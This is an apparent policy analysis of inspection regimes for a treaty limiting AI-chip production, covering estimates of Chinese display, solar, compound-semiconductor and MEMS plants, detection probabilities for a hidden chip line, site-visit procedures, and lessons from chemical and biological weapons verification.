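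A government willing to build a hidden chip line would probably also be willing to file a false declaration. Iraq, for example, declared only one of its 30 sites. Requiring declarations would not by itself reveal the hidden line, but it would leave the government with worse options.

If the government left the plant off its list, any proof that the plant met a trigger would expose a violation. If it declared the plant but not the line, each year's form would have to be consistent with satellite images, suppliers' records and what employees knew. If it moved the line to a site too small to declare, it would no longer have a large factory to hide the line in.

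How much this helps depends on how likely somebody is to notice a contradiction. Suppose satellites, trade records and insiders each have an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing the lie in a given year. The chance that at least one exposes it within five years is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. If each chance is only 1 per cent, the five-year chance falls to 14 per cent, about the same as from random visits at the OPCW's current rate. Nobody has measured the true chances, and honest mistakes in declarations would lower them, because a false entry is harder to notice among many careless ones.

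A false declaration would be hardest to detect in a country whose own firms make and service the listed tools. No foreign supplier would have records that contradicted the declaration, and satellite images might not reveal a production line installed in an existing building. Other states would then depend almost entirely on reports from insiders, unless the treaty allowed inspectors into the building.

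## How heavy would the burden be in China?

China has most of the world's display and solar capacity, so a duty to declare plants in all four industries would fall mainly on Chinese firms. The country probably has between 500 and 1,300 such plants, most of them solar. A rule that left out solar would probably cover 230 to 360 plants in China. These are estimates because a treaty would have to count plants, and industry bodies mostly publish capacity.

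### Display plants

The best worldwide count of display fabs comes from Counterpoint Research, a market research firm. Its update for the first quarter of 2026 covers 137 fabs, 100 for LCDs and 37 for OLEDs. The total includes planned fabs, and there is no separate figure for China.

China's share of capacity is better known. Counterpoint Research estimates that Chinese plants process nearly 75 per cent of the world's display glass by area. According to Chen Yanshun, vice-chairman of China's optics and optoelectronics industry association, China has nearly 70 per cent of LCD capacity and accounted for 77 per cent of the panel area shipped in 2025 (卢, 2026).

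Three-quarters of the 137 fabs is about 103, but China probably has fewer, because its plants are larger than average. TrendForce's *New 8.6-Gen Fabs Accelerate Capacity Shift, Putting Smaller LCD Lines Under Pressure* (2026) describes Taiwanese firms closing older lines that use small sheets while Chinese firms raise output at plants that use large ones. If China has 75 per cent of capacity, and its average fab has r times the capacity of the average fab elsewhere, its share of the fabs is 3/(3 + r). That gives 82 fabs if r is 2 and 59 if r is 4, so a reasonable range is 60 to 80.

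### Solar plants

Solar statistics are in gigawatts (GW), the combined peak power of the panels that a year's output could supply. IEA PVPS's *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (2025), from the International Energy Agency's solar research programme, gives these capacities for the end of 2024:

| Step | World | China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 1,395 GW | 1,349 GW | 97% |
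| Cells | 1,427 GW | 1,302 GW | 91% |
| Modules | 1,405 GW | 1,156 GW | 82% |

The programme puts world polysilicon capacity at 3.25 million tonnes a year and China's share of output at 93 per cent. If its share of capacity is similar, China can make about 3 million tonnes a year.

Estimating the number of plants from total capacity requires a typical plant size, and sizes vary a lot. PV Tech's *Fab & Facilities* reported in 2023 that Canadian Solar would build a 5 GW wafer plant in Thailand and a 5 GW cell plant in Indiana. PV Tech also reported that Trina Solar agreed in 2020 to build an 8.5 GW cell plant in Jiangsu, and that a wafer plant planned for a 30-hectare site in northern Spain would have a capacity of 20 GW.

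If wafer plants have 5 to 20 GW of capacity each, China would have 65 to 270 of them. It would have 85 to 260 cell plants if each has 5 to 15 GW, and 115 to 385 module plants, which are simpler and often smaller, if each has 3 to 10 GW. If polysilicon plants make 50,000 to 150,000 tonnes a year each, there would be another 20 to 60 plants. The total is 285 to 975 plants, but the number of sites is lower because some large firms carry out several steps at one location.

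IEA's *Recent trends* projects that China will supply just over 70 per cent of the world's demand for solar modules in 2030, down from 80 per cent in 2024, as India and the United States make more of their own.

### Compound-semiconductor and MEMS plants

The estimates for these two industries use older data. SEMI's *Power & Compound Fab Report* (2026), from the chip equipment makers' trade association, counts 768 fabs and lines in volume production in 2025, including plants that make power devices from ordinary silicon. An earlier edition classed 530 of about 890 entries, or roughly 60 per cent, as compound-related. The same share of 768 would be about 460.

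The only published figure for China's share is a forecast by SEMI (2021) that the country would have 33 per cent of power and compound capacity by 2023. A range of 30 to 45 per cent allows for forecast error and later growth, and would mean 140 to 210 compound-semiconductor plants in China. SEMI's total leaves out plants that only grow crystal layers on wafers for others to process, so the number would be higher under a treaty that covered them.

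SEMI's *MEMS & Sensors Fab Report* (2026) covers 467 facilities and lines. Many of these make image sensors, which are silicon chips. A 2019 SEMI forecast implied that about 60 per cent of the facilities would make MEMS, alone or alongside image sensors. The same share of the 467 would be about 280 worldwide.

The same forecast had China rising from sixth to third place in MEMS and sensor capacity by 2023. The third-largest region cannot have more than a third of the total, and a share of 10 to 25 per cent seems plausible. China would then have 30 to 70 MEMS plants. Some would be small, since 75 of the 428 facilities in an older edition of SEMI's *MEMS & Sensors Fab Report* were research or pilot lines.

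| Industry | Plants worldwide | Plants in China | China's share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 137, including planned fabs | 60–80 | About 75% |
| Polysilicon | 20–65 | 20–60 | About 93% (of output) |
| Solar wafers | 70–280 | 65–270 | 97% |
| Solar cells | 95–285 | 85–260 | 91% |
| Solar modules | 140–470 | 115–385 | 82% |
| Compound semiconductors | About 460 | 140–210 | 33% (2021 forecast, with silicon power devices) |
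| MEMS | About 280 | 30–70 | Third-largest region (2019 forecast) |
| Total | | 515–1,335 | |

The world figures for solar are probably too low, because they are based on plant sizes in China and plants elsewhere tend to be smaller. The total for China is uncertain by a factor of more than two, almost entirely because of solar. Negotiators could quickly reduce this uncertainty by asking China for a list of its plants, though they would then need a way to check the list.

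Outsiders could do part of that check from public records. *Spatial-temporal Development Dataset of Photovoltaic Equipment Manufacturing Enterprises in China (2006-2021)* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists Chinese solar manufacturers found through company registries, industry websites and an online map. But a registry lists companies rather than buildings, and a company can stay registered long after its plant has stopped producing.

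### Idle plants and changes of owner

Much of China's solar capacity is idle. Chinese plants made 660 GW of cells in 2025, according to IEA PVPS's *China 2025 Country Update*, or about half of what their end-2024 capacity allowed. VDMA (2026), the German engineering association, puts world module capacity at about 1,460 GW at the end of 2025, while manufacturers shipped only about 706 GW that year.

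Output then fell further. TaiyangNews' *CPIA* reports that, according to the Chinese solar industry association, cell output in the first half of 2026 was 22 per cent lower than a year earlier and module output was 35 per cent lower. At that rate, China would use about 40 per cent of its cell capacity and 35 per cent of its module capacity over the full year.

More closures are likely. S&P Ratings (China)'s *China's Photovoltaic Industry* (2026) describes losses across the industry and notes that the government planned to end a 9 per cent export tax rebate in April. S&P Ratings (China)'s *光伏“反内卷”下的深度调整，谁能在寒冬活下来？* (2025) notes that most solar manufacturers are private, so the state has less control over how they cut capacity than it has in steel or coal. Even Beijing might therefore struggle to say which factory halls are empty in any given month.

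If a quarter of China's solar plants closed, between 70 and 245 factories would be left empty. Treating every one as a possible hiding place would create more work than covering the whole Chinese display industry. The case for doing so is weak, because a solar factory is a much poorer hiding place than an empty display plant.

Most of the empty display plants are outside China. Counterpoint estimates that Chinese display plants have run at about 85 per cent of capacity for six quarters, while TechNode (2026) describes makers elsewhere closing, selling or repurposing older LCD factories. Counterpoint Research's *China’s Share in Global Display Capacity to Reach 75% in 2028* lists four closures in Japan alone between 2024 and 2026. A duty to report closed cleanrooms would therefore affect Taiwan and Japan at least as much as China, which might make it easier for Chinese negotiators to accept.

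Mergers affect the number of sites less. When TCL CSOT bought LG Display's LCD line and module factory in Guangzhou, as China Daily reported in 2025, both sites stayed open. A treaty that gave each site a permanent number, independent of its owner, would avoid counting a plant twice or losing track of it after a sale.

### What twenty visits a year would find

Suppose that China declares N sites and that one of them contains a hidden chip line. Inspectors make n visits a year to different sites, chosen at random, and a visit to the guilty site has a chance q of finding the line. The chance of detection in one year is

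qn/N

and the chance of detection within T years is

1 − (1 − qn/N)^T

If there are 1,000 sites, inspectors make 20 visits a year, and a visit to the right site has a 90 per cent chance of success, the overall chance of success is 1.8 per cent a year (0.9 × 20/1,000) and about 17 per cent over ten years.

Now suppose the declarations contain enough detail for inspectors to pick out the 100 most relevant sites, and the hidden line is in one of them. The same 20 visits would then have an 18 per cent chance of finding it each year and an 86 per cent chance over ten years.

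The estimated plant numbers give a similar picture:

| Sites in the draw | N | One year | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-number case | 1,000 | 1.8% | 3.6% | 17% |
| Most relevant sites only | 100 | 18% | 33% | 86% |
| All estimated adjacent plants in China | 515–1,335 | 1.3–3.5% | 2.7–6.9% | 13–30% |
| The same without solar | 230–360 | 5.0–7.8% | 10–15% | 40–56% |
| Display and MEMS plants only | 90–150 | 12–20% | 23–36% | 72–89% |

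Dropping solar plants from the draw would roughly triple the yearly chance of finding a line in one of the other plants, and the earlier grades suggest that solar plants are the least useful to a cheat. The last row slightly overstates how well a focused regime would work, because some compound-semiconductor plants use silicon wafers and also deserve attention, though SEMI's published totals don't show how many of these plants there are.

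The two-year column is probably a better guide than the ten-year one, because a hidden line would not need to run for a decade. About 80 wafers of logic dies would be enough for a banned training run. A government might spend a year installing tools and another year making chips, then remove the tools. Inspectors who picked sites from a list of 1,000 would almost certainly miss the line. With a list of 100, they would have about a one-in-three chance of finding it, which might worry the government but would not reassure its rivals.

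The value of q is a guess. If inspectors found the line on only half of their visits to the guilty site, the yearly chance in the 100-site case would fall from 18 to 10 per cent, and the ten-year chance from 86 to 65 per cent. The formula also treats visits as independent, but if one team misses a line behind a false wall, the next team might miss it too. Suppose half of all hidden lines are so well concealed that no visit would find them, and that inspectors would find the rest on any visit to the site. The ten-year chance would then be 45 per cent, and extra visits could never raise it above 50 per cent.

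Inspectors could also visit the 100 sites in rotation, reaching each one every five years. If q is 0.9 and the visits are independent, a line that ran for ten years would get two visits and have a 99 per cent chance of being discovered. But after each visit, the site's owner would know that the next was almost five years away, which is more than enough time to make the chips. A random draw would give somewhat less coverage, but no owner could be sure of such a gap between visits.

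Focusing inspections on 100 of the 1,000 sites improves detection only if the chance that the guilty site is among them, p, is above one in ten. The yearly chance of detection is then 18 per cent multiplied by p, compared with 1.8 per cent when inspectors draw from all 1,000 sites. With a reasonable tool list, p should easily exceed one in ten, as long as the cheat doesn't choose a site with the inspectors' list in mind.

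### The cost of more visits

Twenty visits a year would be a small burden. At the chemical regime's rate of 8.3 inspector-days per visit to an ordinary plant, they would take 166 inspector-days, which two full-time inspectors could nearly cover. Visiting all 1,000 adjacent plants in China every year would take about 8,300 inspector-days, more than twice the 3,530 that the OPCW recorded for all its inspections and missions worldwide in 2024. Of those 3,530, 1,307 were for chemical weapons work rather than industry.

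OPCW verification costs roughly €9,400 per inspector-day, calculated by dividing its 2026 verification budget of about €33.2 million by the 3,530 inspector-days of 2024. That figure includes the office staff who plan visits and process declarations. At the same rate, 20 visits a year would cost about €1.6 million and 1,000 visits about €78 million.

The larger sum would be a serious expense for an international inspectorate but small relative to the size of the industry inspected. TCL CSOT (2026) puts the investment in its new OLED plant in Guangzhou at US$4.34 billion, so a year of visits to 1,000 sites would cost about 2 per cent of that amount.

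Large panel plants would probably need longer visits than chemical plants do, because inspectors would have to rule out a hidden chip line in several very large buildings. The main production floor usually sits above levels full of pumps, pipes and air handlers, and a small chip line could fit in a corner of any level. Inspectors would also have to identify tools that look alike from the outside and change into cleanroom clothing each time they entered a clean area.

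A chemical visit takes 8.3 inspector-days. Three inspectors spend one day on site, and the rest is overhead of nearly two days per person. If a panel plant needed six inspectors for three days, with the same overhead per person, the visit would take about 29 inspector-days, more than the 20.8 that the OPCW spends on a Schedule 1 site. If 100 of the 1,000 sites were this demanding, annual visits to all 1,000 would take about 10,400 inspector-days instead of 8,300.

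More visits would also mean more false alarms. *Inspection and crime prevention* describes a model by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir in which an inspection can wrongly accuse an innocent party as well as miss a guilty one. Suppose that 5 per cent of visits to innocent plants raised a suspicion that took weeks to clear up. Twenty visits a year would produce about one false alarm, while a thousand would produce about 50, alongside at most one real discovery. Each false alarm could become a dispute between Beijing and Washington, so a large programme would need a much more reliable way of clearing plants than a small one.

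For most Chinese firms, the routine burden would be paperwork. If each site's declaration took one person a week, 1,000 sites would need about 22 full-time staff in total. Inspectors would rarely visit most firms, but they would visit those with the most relevant equipment more often. If the draw for inspections were limited to 100 such sites, each would be inspected once every five years on average.

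### The effect of a national ceiling

The chemical regime allows three visits a year plus 5 per cent of a country's declared sites, up to a maximum of 20 visits. Under that rule, China would reach the maximum with 340 sites. If it declared 1,000, inspectors could visit only 2 per cent of them in a year.

Countries with smaller industries would be inspected at a much higher rate. Suppose that 20 other countries each declared 25 sites. The formula would allow four visits a year to each country, or 80 in total for 500 sites. China would then have two-thirds of the world's declared sites but receive one-fifth of the visits, and a plant elsewhere would be eight times as likely to be inspected as a plant in China. If one aim of the treaty is to reassure other states about the country with the most plants, plants in China should be more likely to be inspected than plants elsewhere.

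Without the maximum, the same formula would allow 53 visits to 1,000 Chinese sites. The extra 33 visits would take about 270 inspector-days. The chance of finding a hidden line over ten years would still be modest, but it would more than double, from 17 to 39 per cent.

A chip treaty that copied the chemical ceiling would also allow fewer visits if it covered a shorter list of sites, however well chosen. If it covered only 100 highly relevant sites in China, the ceiling would fall to eight visits, and the ten-year chance of detection would be 53 per cent rather than 86. To get 20 visits to those 100 sites, other states would have to insist that China also declare at least 240 plants that hardly matter.

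China could reasonably object to removing the ceiling. If inspectors divided their visits in proportion to the number of sites, two-thirds of all visits in the example would take place in China, and its officials could complain that the regime was aimed at them. A limit for each site would be easier to defend. It could guarantee that no plant in any country received more than, say, one routine visit a year. Negotiators could also limit each country's annual visits to a share of its most relevant sites, such as 20 per cent. Every country would then face the same rate, and a government could reduce the number of visits only by having fewer such sites.

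### Where would a cheat go?

All the figures for a focused draw hold only if the hidden line is in the group that inspectors visit. A government that knew the selection rule would have a strong reason to put the line elsewhere. If inspectors visited only the 100 most relevant sites, they would have no chance of detecting a line at the other 900.

Inspection games, a branch of game theory, model this problem with an inspector who has limited resources and an "inspectee" who may break the rules, each choosing a strategy in anticipation of the other's. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) notes that such a game typically has a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides randomise. They do so because the inspectee would avoid places that the inspector always visited, and the inspector would go to a place where the inspectee always cheated.

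In the simplest version, a hidden line would be equally useful to the cheat at every site. The inspector should then make the chance of detection equal everywhere, because the cheat would choose any class of site where it was lower. If a visit is equally likely to find the line wherever it is hidden, each site should have the same chance of a visit. That brings the inspector back to 1.8 per cent a year, and focusing on 100 sites would achieve nothing against a well-informed cheat.

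Some sites are harder to search than others. *Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (2024) models this by letting the chance of detection vary by location. To equalise the risk of detection across sites, inspectors should allocate visits to each class of site in proportion to N/q, where N is the number of sites in the class and q is the chance that a visit finds a hidden line. If a visit to a large panel plant were half as likely to find a hidden line as a visit to a small MEMS plant, the panel plant would need twice as many visits.

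But sites are not equally useful to a cheat, and this is what saves the idea of focusing. Suppose that a hidden line is worth v to the government if it succeeds and that exposure would cost L. If d is the chance of detection, cheating has an expected value of

v(1 − d) − Ld

which is negative when d is greater than v/(v + L). A site that would be of little use needs only a small chance of detection to make cheating there unattractive.

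Suppose that, among the same 1,000 sites, a line is worth 10 to its owner at each of the 100 most relevant sites but only 1 at each of the other 900, because the owner would have to bring in nearly everything and risk exposure while doing so. Suppose also that an owner who is exposed loses 100. To deter owners, inspectors would then need a detection chance of 9.1 per cent a year at the relevant sites and 1 per cent at the others. With q at 0.9, that takes about ten visits a year to each group, so 20 a year in total would be just enough.

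In this example, inspectors are nine times as likely to visit each relevant site as any other site, but they could still visit any of the others. A cheat who moved to a low-relevance site to escape inspection would give up most of the benefit and still run some risk.

The result depends heavily on the assumed values. If the loss from exposure were 50 instead of 100, deterrence would require about 38 visits. If that loss stayed at 100 but a low-relevance site were worth 5 instead of 1, it would require about 58, because the 900 sites would all need serious attention. The number of visits therefore depends mainly on how much harder it would be to run a chip line in, say, a solar plant than in a display plant. The earlier grades suggest that the difference is large for a line that would rely on the plant's own tools. It would be much smaller for a line that needed only a building, since the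 government would have to bring the equipment to either plant.

That is a good reason to be cautious about the 86 per cent figure. Focused visits would work well against a government that wanted to use a MEMS plant's etchers or a display maker's packaging line. But a government that only wanted space for its own tools could choose a warehouse or battery factory that no declaration covered, and inspectors would miss it however they divided their 20 visits among declared plants. Visits to adjacent plants would still keep it from using the most convenient buildings.

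A cheat might also divide the work among several plants, such as by making interposers at one and packaging the chips at another. *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2017) studies an attacker who can strike several locations at once. For a chip programme, dividing the work would increase the risk of discovery. If each of three plants independently had a 9.1 per cent chance of being detected in a year, inspectors would have about a 25 per cent chance of finding at least one.

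Inspectors would have to choose when to visit as well as where. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a game devised by Melvin Dresher, in which an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover, and the inspectee can count the visits already made. The same would be true under a treaty with an annual ceiling on visits. If inspectors had used all 20 of China's visits by October, no plant in the country would face a routine inspection until January.

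A small example shows how inspectors should respond. Suppose they have one visit left to a single plant and two months left in the year. A cheat needs one month, gains 1 if successful and loses 1 if caught, and a visit always finds the violation. Let p be the chance that inspectors come in the first month. Cheating at once has an expected value of (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Waiting has an expected value of p, because the cheat can safely use the second month if the visit has already happened, and otherwise expects inspectors and does nothing. The two are equal when p is one-third, so inspectors should save the visit for the second month two times out of three.

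The inspector does better still by committing to the odds of a visit in advance. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, this commitment leads the inspectee to obey the rules as long as any visits remain. For a chip treaty, this suggests that the inspectorate should publish the odds for each class of plant but keep the draw secret. It should also avoid running out of visits. The treaty could cap the average number of visits over several years instead of setting a fixed limit for each year, so that no government could ever be sure that the inspectors had finished.

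## What would inspectors do on site, and would states accept them?

The odds of finding a hidden chip line depend partly on what inspectors can do once they reach the right site. No treaty has sent inspectors into display or MEMS plants to look for chip production, so the OPCW's routine at ordinary chemical plants is the best starting point. The example used here is Arden Display Works, the plant in the model declaration, which has an LCD line in building A, a packaging line for power-management chips in building B and an empty cleanroom in building C.

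### A day at Arden

Four inspectors arrive after five days' notice and start by comparing the declared site plan with a satellite image and with the buildings themselves. They also measure a few halls. If a building is 200 metres long on the outside and its rooms add up to 170, the owner has to explain the other 30. This step can show that the declaration includes every building and floor, but not what any machine does.

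A chip treaty should define a site by its buildings, whoever operates them. In the chemical regime, a plant site covers what one operator controls, as BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* explains, so an independent business on the same land can fall outside it. Innolux already offers customers production space inside its display buildings. If Arden leased building C to a tenant, a rule copied from the chemical regime could exclude the tenant's line from inspection.

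The team then walks the cleanrooms to check that working halls hold roughly what the owner declared and that empty halls are empty. If a pump were running in building C, the owner would have to explain why. Five days is too short to remove a large lithography machine without leaving traces such as cut pipes, but long enough to clear out wafers, small tools and paperwork.

Size is the main difficulty. Suppose Arden has 50,000 square metres of cleanroom and another 100,000 on the service floors above and below. If the team splits into two pairs that each cover 5,000 square metres an hour, they will see 60,000 of the 150,000 square metres in six hours. If they chose areas at random, they would have at most a 40 per cent chance of finding a line. With 20 visits a year among 100 relevant sites, the yearly chance of detection would then be 8 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if each visit had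 a 90 per cent chance of success.

A chip line needs specialty gases, very pure water and exhaust treatment, and a separate supply would be expensive and easy to spot. Inspectors could therefore find most of the places where a line might run by starting at the gas store, the water plant and the exhaust scrubbers, and following each main pipe to the halls it serves. A team could walk through a MEMS plant with 4,000 square metres of cleanroom in a morning.

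Next, the inspectors count the listed tools and check their serial numbers against export records. At Arden they should find a few copper-plating tools and no fine lithography tools for wafers. A match shows what the plant could do that day, but not what it uses the tools for.

Inspectors can learn more about a line's use from the material on it. An LCD line carries sheets of glass, which are easy to tell apart from silicon wafers. On Arden's packaging line, inspectors could distinguish the chips from AI chips by their size. A power-management chip is usually a few millimetres across, whereas the H100's logic die covers about 800 square millimetres and sits beside stacks of memory. Some network and server chips are nearly as large and use the same memory, so a plant that packaged those would be much harder to clear.

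Nearly everything in a MEMS plant is silicon, so inspectors would need a microscope to tell MEMS devices from logic chips. An ordinary optical microscope can separate lines about 0.3 micrometres apart. If a plant declares that it prints nothing finer than 0.5 micrometres, any pattern too fine for the microscope is a warning sign. But the top layers of wiring on a finished logic chip are coarse and hide the fine layers underneath. Inspectors would therefore have to see logic wafers partway through production, and the plant might not have any on the day of the visit.

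Inspectors would next check records. At ordinary chemical plants, BIS expects spot checks of production logs, maintenance records and utility reports to be enough. Similar checks at Arden would expose a switch to mass production of AI chips but could easily miss a small job. Fewer than 50 large panels could carry 1,600 chips, and a line that processes several hundred panels a month might plausibly scrap that many panels. Inspectors would learn more from deliveries, because Arden can't package AI chips without logic dies and HBM from elsewhere, and it would have difficulty explaining why it had HBM in its store.

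Finally, the team asks about anything it has not seen. The UKNA warns chemical firms that inspectors may want to enter locked buildings and disused plants, so the team would probably ask to enter building C. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2021) lets chemical inspectors look at other parts of a site to clear up an ambiguity. If Arden said that one bay held a customer's secret project, the inspectors could ask to look through a window or read the bay's electricity meter. If Arden refused, the question would remain open, but the inspectors would record the refusal in their report.

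### An answer without the recipe

Inspectors would check whether anyone is making or packaging silicon logic at the site. They can mostly tell from the kinds of objects present, without seeing the numbers and settings that contain a firm's most valuable secrets.

| What inspectors need to know | What would show it | What the owner can keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Does the plant work on silicon? | Wafers or panels on the line | The make-up of each film |
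| Could it print AI logic? | Model of the lithography machine | Machine settings and circuit patterns |
| Does it package large chips with memory? | Size and layout of a package | The customer and the chip's design |
| Is the declared output about right? | Wafers or panels started, in ranges | Yield, meaning the share that works |
| Is a closed hall in use? | Pipes, meters and exhaust | Plans for the hall |

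Chemical inspectors already work this way. BIS advises firms to point out that their sites lack typical signs of Schedule 1 production, such as blast protection, decontamination equipment and armed guards. It also recognises that many sites have some of these for good reasons. A chip inspectorate could draw up its own list of signs, with HBM and carriers for 300-millimetre wafers near the top.

### What owners and governments would fear

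Owners would worry that inspectors could work out secrets from what they saw. Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, argued on behalf of the United States that a biotechnology plant's capacity reveals its market and profits, and that even the ordinary arrangement of its equipment may be what makes it efficient. The same concern applies to a display plant, where an inspector who counted the panels entering a line and the good ones leaving it would know the yield, and the label on a box of panels might name a customer.

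Managed access deals with much of this. A firm can cover labels and, as BIS suggests, plan the tour to avoid sensitive areas. Canada's foreign ministry tells chemical firms that they can black out parts of their records but must still find a way to show that they comply. In Britain, officials check that inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives before they leave, and unauthorised disclosure of information obtained under the Chemical Weapons Act is a crime.

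It works less well for the layout of a line, because inspectors cannot check the tools without seeing where they are. Inspectors also remember what they see. Somebody who spent ten years at a Korean display maker would be very good at recognising a disguised tool, but a Chinese display maker would be especially reluctant to let that person in. Under the chemical regime, governments can reject individual inspectors. A chip treaty could also bar inspectors from working for a competitor for several years afterwards, though this would make people with the right experience harder to recruit.

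Governments also worry that inspections could reveal military secrets. Some compound-semiconductor plants make radar chips, and some MEMS plants make motion sensors for guided weapons. But if a treaty exempted every plant with military work, a state could hide a chip line in one of them. Another worry is that inspectors might spy. In 1999, American officials told reporters that US intelligence agents had worked under cover of the UN weapons inspections in Iraq.

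China would have a particular reason to fear that declarations would become a list of sanctions targets. Arden's declaration, for example, names the firm that services its tools, so Washington would know which service contracts to cut off. A treaty could forbid members to use declarations this way, but a government could claim to have learned the same facts elsewhere. This strengthens the case for showing the tool lists only to the Technical Body.

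### Chinese secrecy and data laws

Several Chinese laws would make a plant manager cautious. Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) prohibits giving data stored in China to an overseas judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. It is unclear whether a treaty inspectorate would count as such a body. The article also requires the authorities to handle foreign requests in line with treaties that China has joined, so a chip treaty could provide a legal way to share the data.

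The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, is vaguer. *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the law also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do some harm if disclosed, and does not clearly define them. *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the revisions mainly affect government agencies and companies with access to state secrets. A television-screen plant probably holds few state secrets, but a plant that makes radar chips could hold many.

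China's newest rules, on supply-chain security, took effect on 31 March 2026 and, according to Yicai Global, treat integrated circuits as a sector with technological bottlenecks. Article 13 prohibits anyone from collecting supply-chain information in China in violation of other laws. Steptoe's *Two Regulations, One Direction* reads this as a cross-reference that makes such work riskier, not as a new ban. Mok's *Provisions on the Security of Industrial and Supply Chains* (2026) explains that the rules also let the authorities investigate international organisations that impose discriminatory restrictions on China's supply chains. An inspectorate whose findings led to trade restrictions might therefore be investigated itself.

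Beijing could still accept inspections despite these laws. China issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and replaced the detailed rules from January 2019. Its industry ministry explained that China had more industrial sites open to inspection than any other country and needed rules to match. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a joint body of 17 government departments coordinates the reception of inspectors. A chip treaty would need a similar law in force before the first visit, specifying what managers may show, because without one they would have good reason to show as little as possible.

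### China's record with chemical inspectors

By the end of 2024 China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. That was more than any other state, according to *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office. Shen (2026), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, put the industrial total above 540 by March 2026 and said there were no outstanding issues.

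In its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Industry Verification* (2023), China says changes to the inspection regime should place no additional burden on industry. It wants simpler procedures, especially when inspectors visit several sites in one trip, and less discretion for inspectors in judging the results. It also wants "equitable geographical distribution" to be the main factor in choosing which OCPFs to inspect. The Convention lists this as one of three factors and does not rank them.

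China has a clear interest in that ranking, because a draw that favours unvisited sites will increasingly select sites in countries with very large industries. The paper proposes counting a site as unvisited again once enough time has passed since its first inspection, which would keep more countries in the draw. In a chip treaty, the same principle would conflict with the case for inspecting plants in China at least as often as plants elsewhere.

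The paper also suggests that return visits should focus on sites with earlier problems or with significant changes in output or in the number of facilities, an approach that would also help a chip treaty. It describes a publicly downloadable catalogue of about 9,000 organic chemicals that China compiled to help firms decide what to declare. A similar catalogue listing chip-making tools by model number would prevent many honest mistakes.

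This record shows that Chinese officials know how to receive foreign inspectors at commercial plants and have done so hundreds of times, but it is much weaker evidence that they would open display or MEMS plants. China has the world's largest chemical industry and loses little when an inspector confirms a tonnage range. It is still trying to catch up in chips despite US export controls, and a list of the tools in its plants would be useful to the US government. The OPCW is also a broad international body, whereas under the MIRI draft the United States would help lead the inspectorate.

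China has been less willing to accept investigations that assign blame. In the same 2026 statement, Shen said the OPCW team that identifies who used chemical weapons goes beyond the Convention's mandate. Beijing might therefore accept routine visits under equal rules more readily than visits based on suspicion, even though there would be more routine visits.

### The protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspection system. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one, and in March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, produced a complete draft. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* describes a system much like the one under discussion for adjacent plants.

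Every year, states would have had to declare laboratories with the highest level of biological containment. They would have had to declare many other sites, including laboratories at the next level down, only if these exceeded a certain size and did specified work such as making vaccines. A new organisation with about 250 staff could have made up to 120 visits a year, half to three-quarters of them to declared sites chosen at random. A country that declared more sites would have been more likely to receive a visit, up to a limit of seven random visits a year.

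The draft gave hosts more protection than the chemical regime does. Hosts would have had 14 days' notice of a random visit, and no more than four people could have taken part. Only hosts could have operated the cameras, and they could have refused most other equipment. Plants that made drugs and antibiotics were exempt from random visits at least until the protocol's first review.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no changes could save it. Mahley said the United States had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, which changed too often for any list to stay accurate. He argued that states would declare an almost random selection of these sites and inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection. He called this "twice-removed randomness" and said it would deter nobody. If the United States had declared 10,000 sites, inspectors making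 seven visits a year would have needed more than 1,400 years to visit them all.

Mahley also argued that inspectors would have almost no chance of finding anything useful at a guilty site and could expose the secrets of an innocent one. If a firm used its right to hide things, rivals could present that as a sign of guilt. He thought the chemical regime was a poor model because chemical weapons ingredients come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, whereas almost any sizeable biology laboratory could do weapons work.

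Drug companies had already made part of this case. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, an August 2000 paper by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, compared the positions of PhRMA, the US drug industry's trade association, and the Federation of American Scientists. Both supported yearly declarations and investigations of suspected violations. The Federation thought visits without an accusation were essential too, but PhRMA thought they did too little good to justify the risk to companies' secrets and reputations.

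The two groups agreed that US law should let site managers, not the government, decide what visitors could see. That might reassure an American firm, but under a chip treaty with the same rule, a cheating government could easily blame the plant's manager for refusing access.

Industry's objections probably made it easier for the United States to reject the protocol, but they may not have decided the outcome. In *The BWC Protocol*, Ward (2004) argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted definitions that could have sheltered illegal work. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted to weaken export controls, and Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds. China and Russia both opposed investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. Ward had been deputy head of the US delegation and had an interest in spreading the blame, but the negotiators'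 own papers record many of these demands.

Industry was also divided. For CSIS (2004), a report from a Washington think tank, more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from drug companies met to plan trial inspections. The negotiations had ended three years earlier, so the trials would have come too late to change the text. Earlier industry groups had disputed the common view that effective monitoring must compromise trade or defence secrets.

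Mahley's objection about numbers is weaker for chips. The earlier estimates imply roughly 1,200 to 2,000 adjacent plants worldwide, and most have large buildings and machines that inspectors can recognise. His objection about small quantities is stronger for chips, because 80 wafers of logic could be enough for a banned training run. Negotiators should expect pressure to exempt some of the most capable plants. The biological draft exempted drug production plants from random visits, and display makers could ask for the same treatment for their new packaging lines, where their customers' secrets are most exposed.

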